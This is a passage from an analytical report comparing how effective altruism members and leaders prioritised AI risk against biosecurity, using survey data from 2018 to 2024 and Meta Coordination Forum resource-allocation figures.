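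Some of biosecurity's rise from 4% to 15% may come from how people answered. In 2018 and 2019 respondents were asked to choose only one top priority, though about a sixth of them chose more. In 2024 the shares for just five causes add up to 106%, which means many people must have named several. Someone who would once have chosen AI alone could now choose both AI and biosecurity, which would lower the ratio of AI to biosecurity even if their views hadn't changed.

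The combined figures for top and near-top priorities are less sensitive to this, because a cause counts whether respondents call it top or near-top. On that measure, AI's lead grew from at most five points to about eight. The change is small, and the respondents were not all the same in both years.

In 2024, highly engaged members still rated AI higher than less engaged members did, while the two groups rated biosecurity about the same. Pedersen and Moss also found that people who thought the very long-term future was the most important consideration tended to give AI a higher priority, but they found no strong link between that belief and the priority given to biosecurity. Results for the whole sample therefore probably understate how far longtermists favour AI.

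### Leaders' views since 2020

In August 2023, 41 of the 45 people invited to the Meta Coordination Forum, an event for people who help build and steer effective altruism, answered a survey before it took place. The invitees included Berger and Zabel, who had worked on biosecurity at Open Philanthropy, as well as Beckstead and MacAskill.

The organisers asked what share of the movement's resources should go to each of several goals over the next five years, and 38 people answered. On average, they gave 47% to reducing existential risks from AI, 12% to reducing those from pandemics and biotechnology, and 7% to reducing others. This survey had a separate category for biosecurity, unlike the supplementary survey of members a few months later.

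| Leaders' ideal shares | AI | Biosecurity | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 30% | Probably about 9% | About 3 to 1 | About 20 points |
| 2020 | 28% | 9% | 3.1 to 1 | 19 points |
| 2023 | 47% | 12% | 3.9 to 1 | 35 points |

The 2020 shares are lower partly because respondents gave 23% to building the movement and comparing causes, which the 2023 organisers asked about in a separate question. Excluding that work raises the 2020 shares to about 36% for AI and 12% for biosecurity, a difference of 24 points, but doesn't change the ratio between them.

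After that adjustment, AI's lead over biosecurity still grew between 2020 and 2023, both as a ratio and as a difference. Biosecurity's share stayed at about 12%, so AI's extra 11 points came from other cause areas. Open Philanthropy's later grants followed a similar pattern.

Deference to Open Philanthropy may partly explain the similarity. Respondents in 2023 also rated how far their organisations deferred to it when setting priorities, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely), and the average was 4.4. Their answers therefore repeat Open Philanthropy's own view to some extent. The guests also differed from one forum to the next, so average answers could have changed without anyone changing their mind.

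Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* asked 25 people at the next forum mainly about funding needs, useful skills and the value of new hires. These questions are closer to those asked in 2017 and 2018 than to the question about dividing resources. A greater need for AI specialists in such a survey could mean that leaders had given AI higher priority, or only that suitable people had become harder to find.
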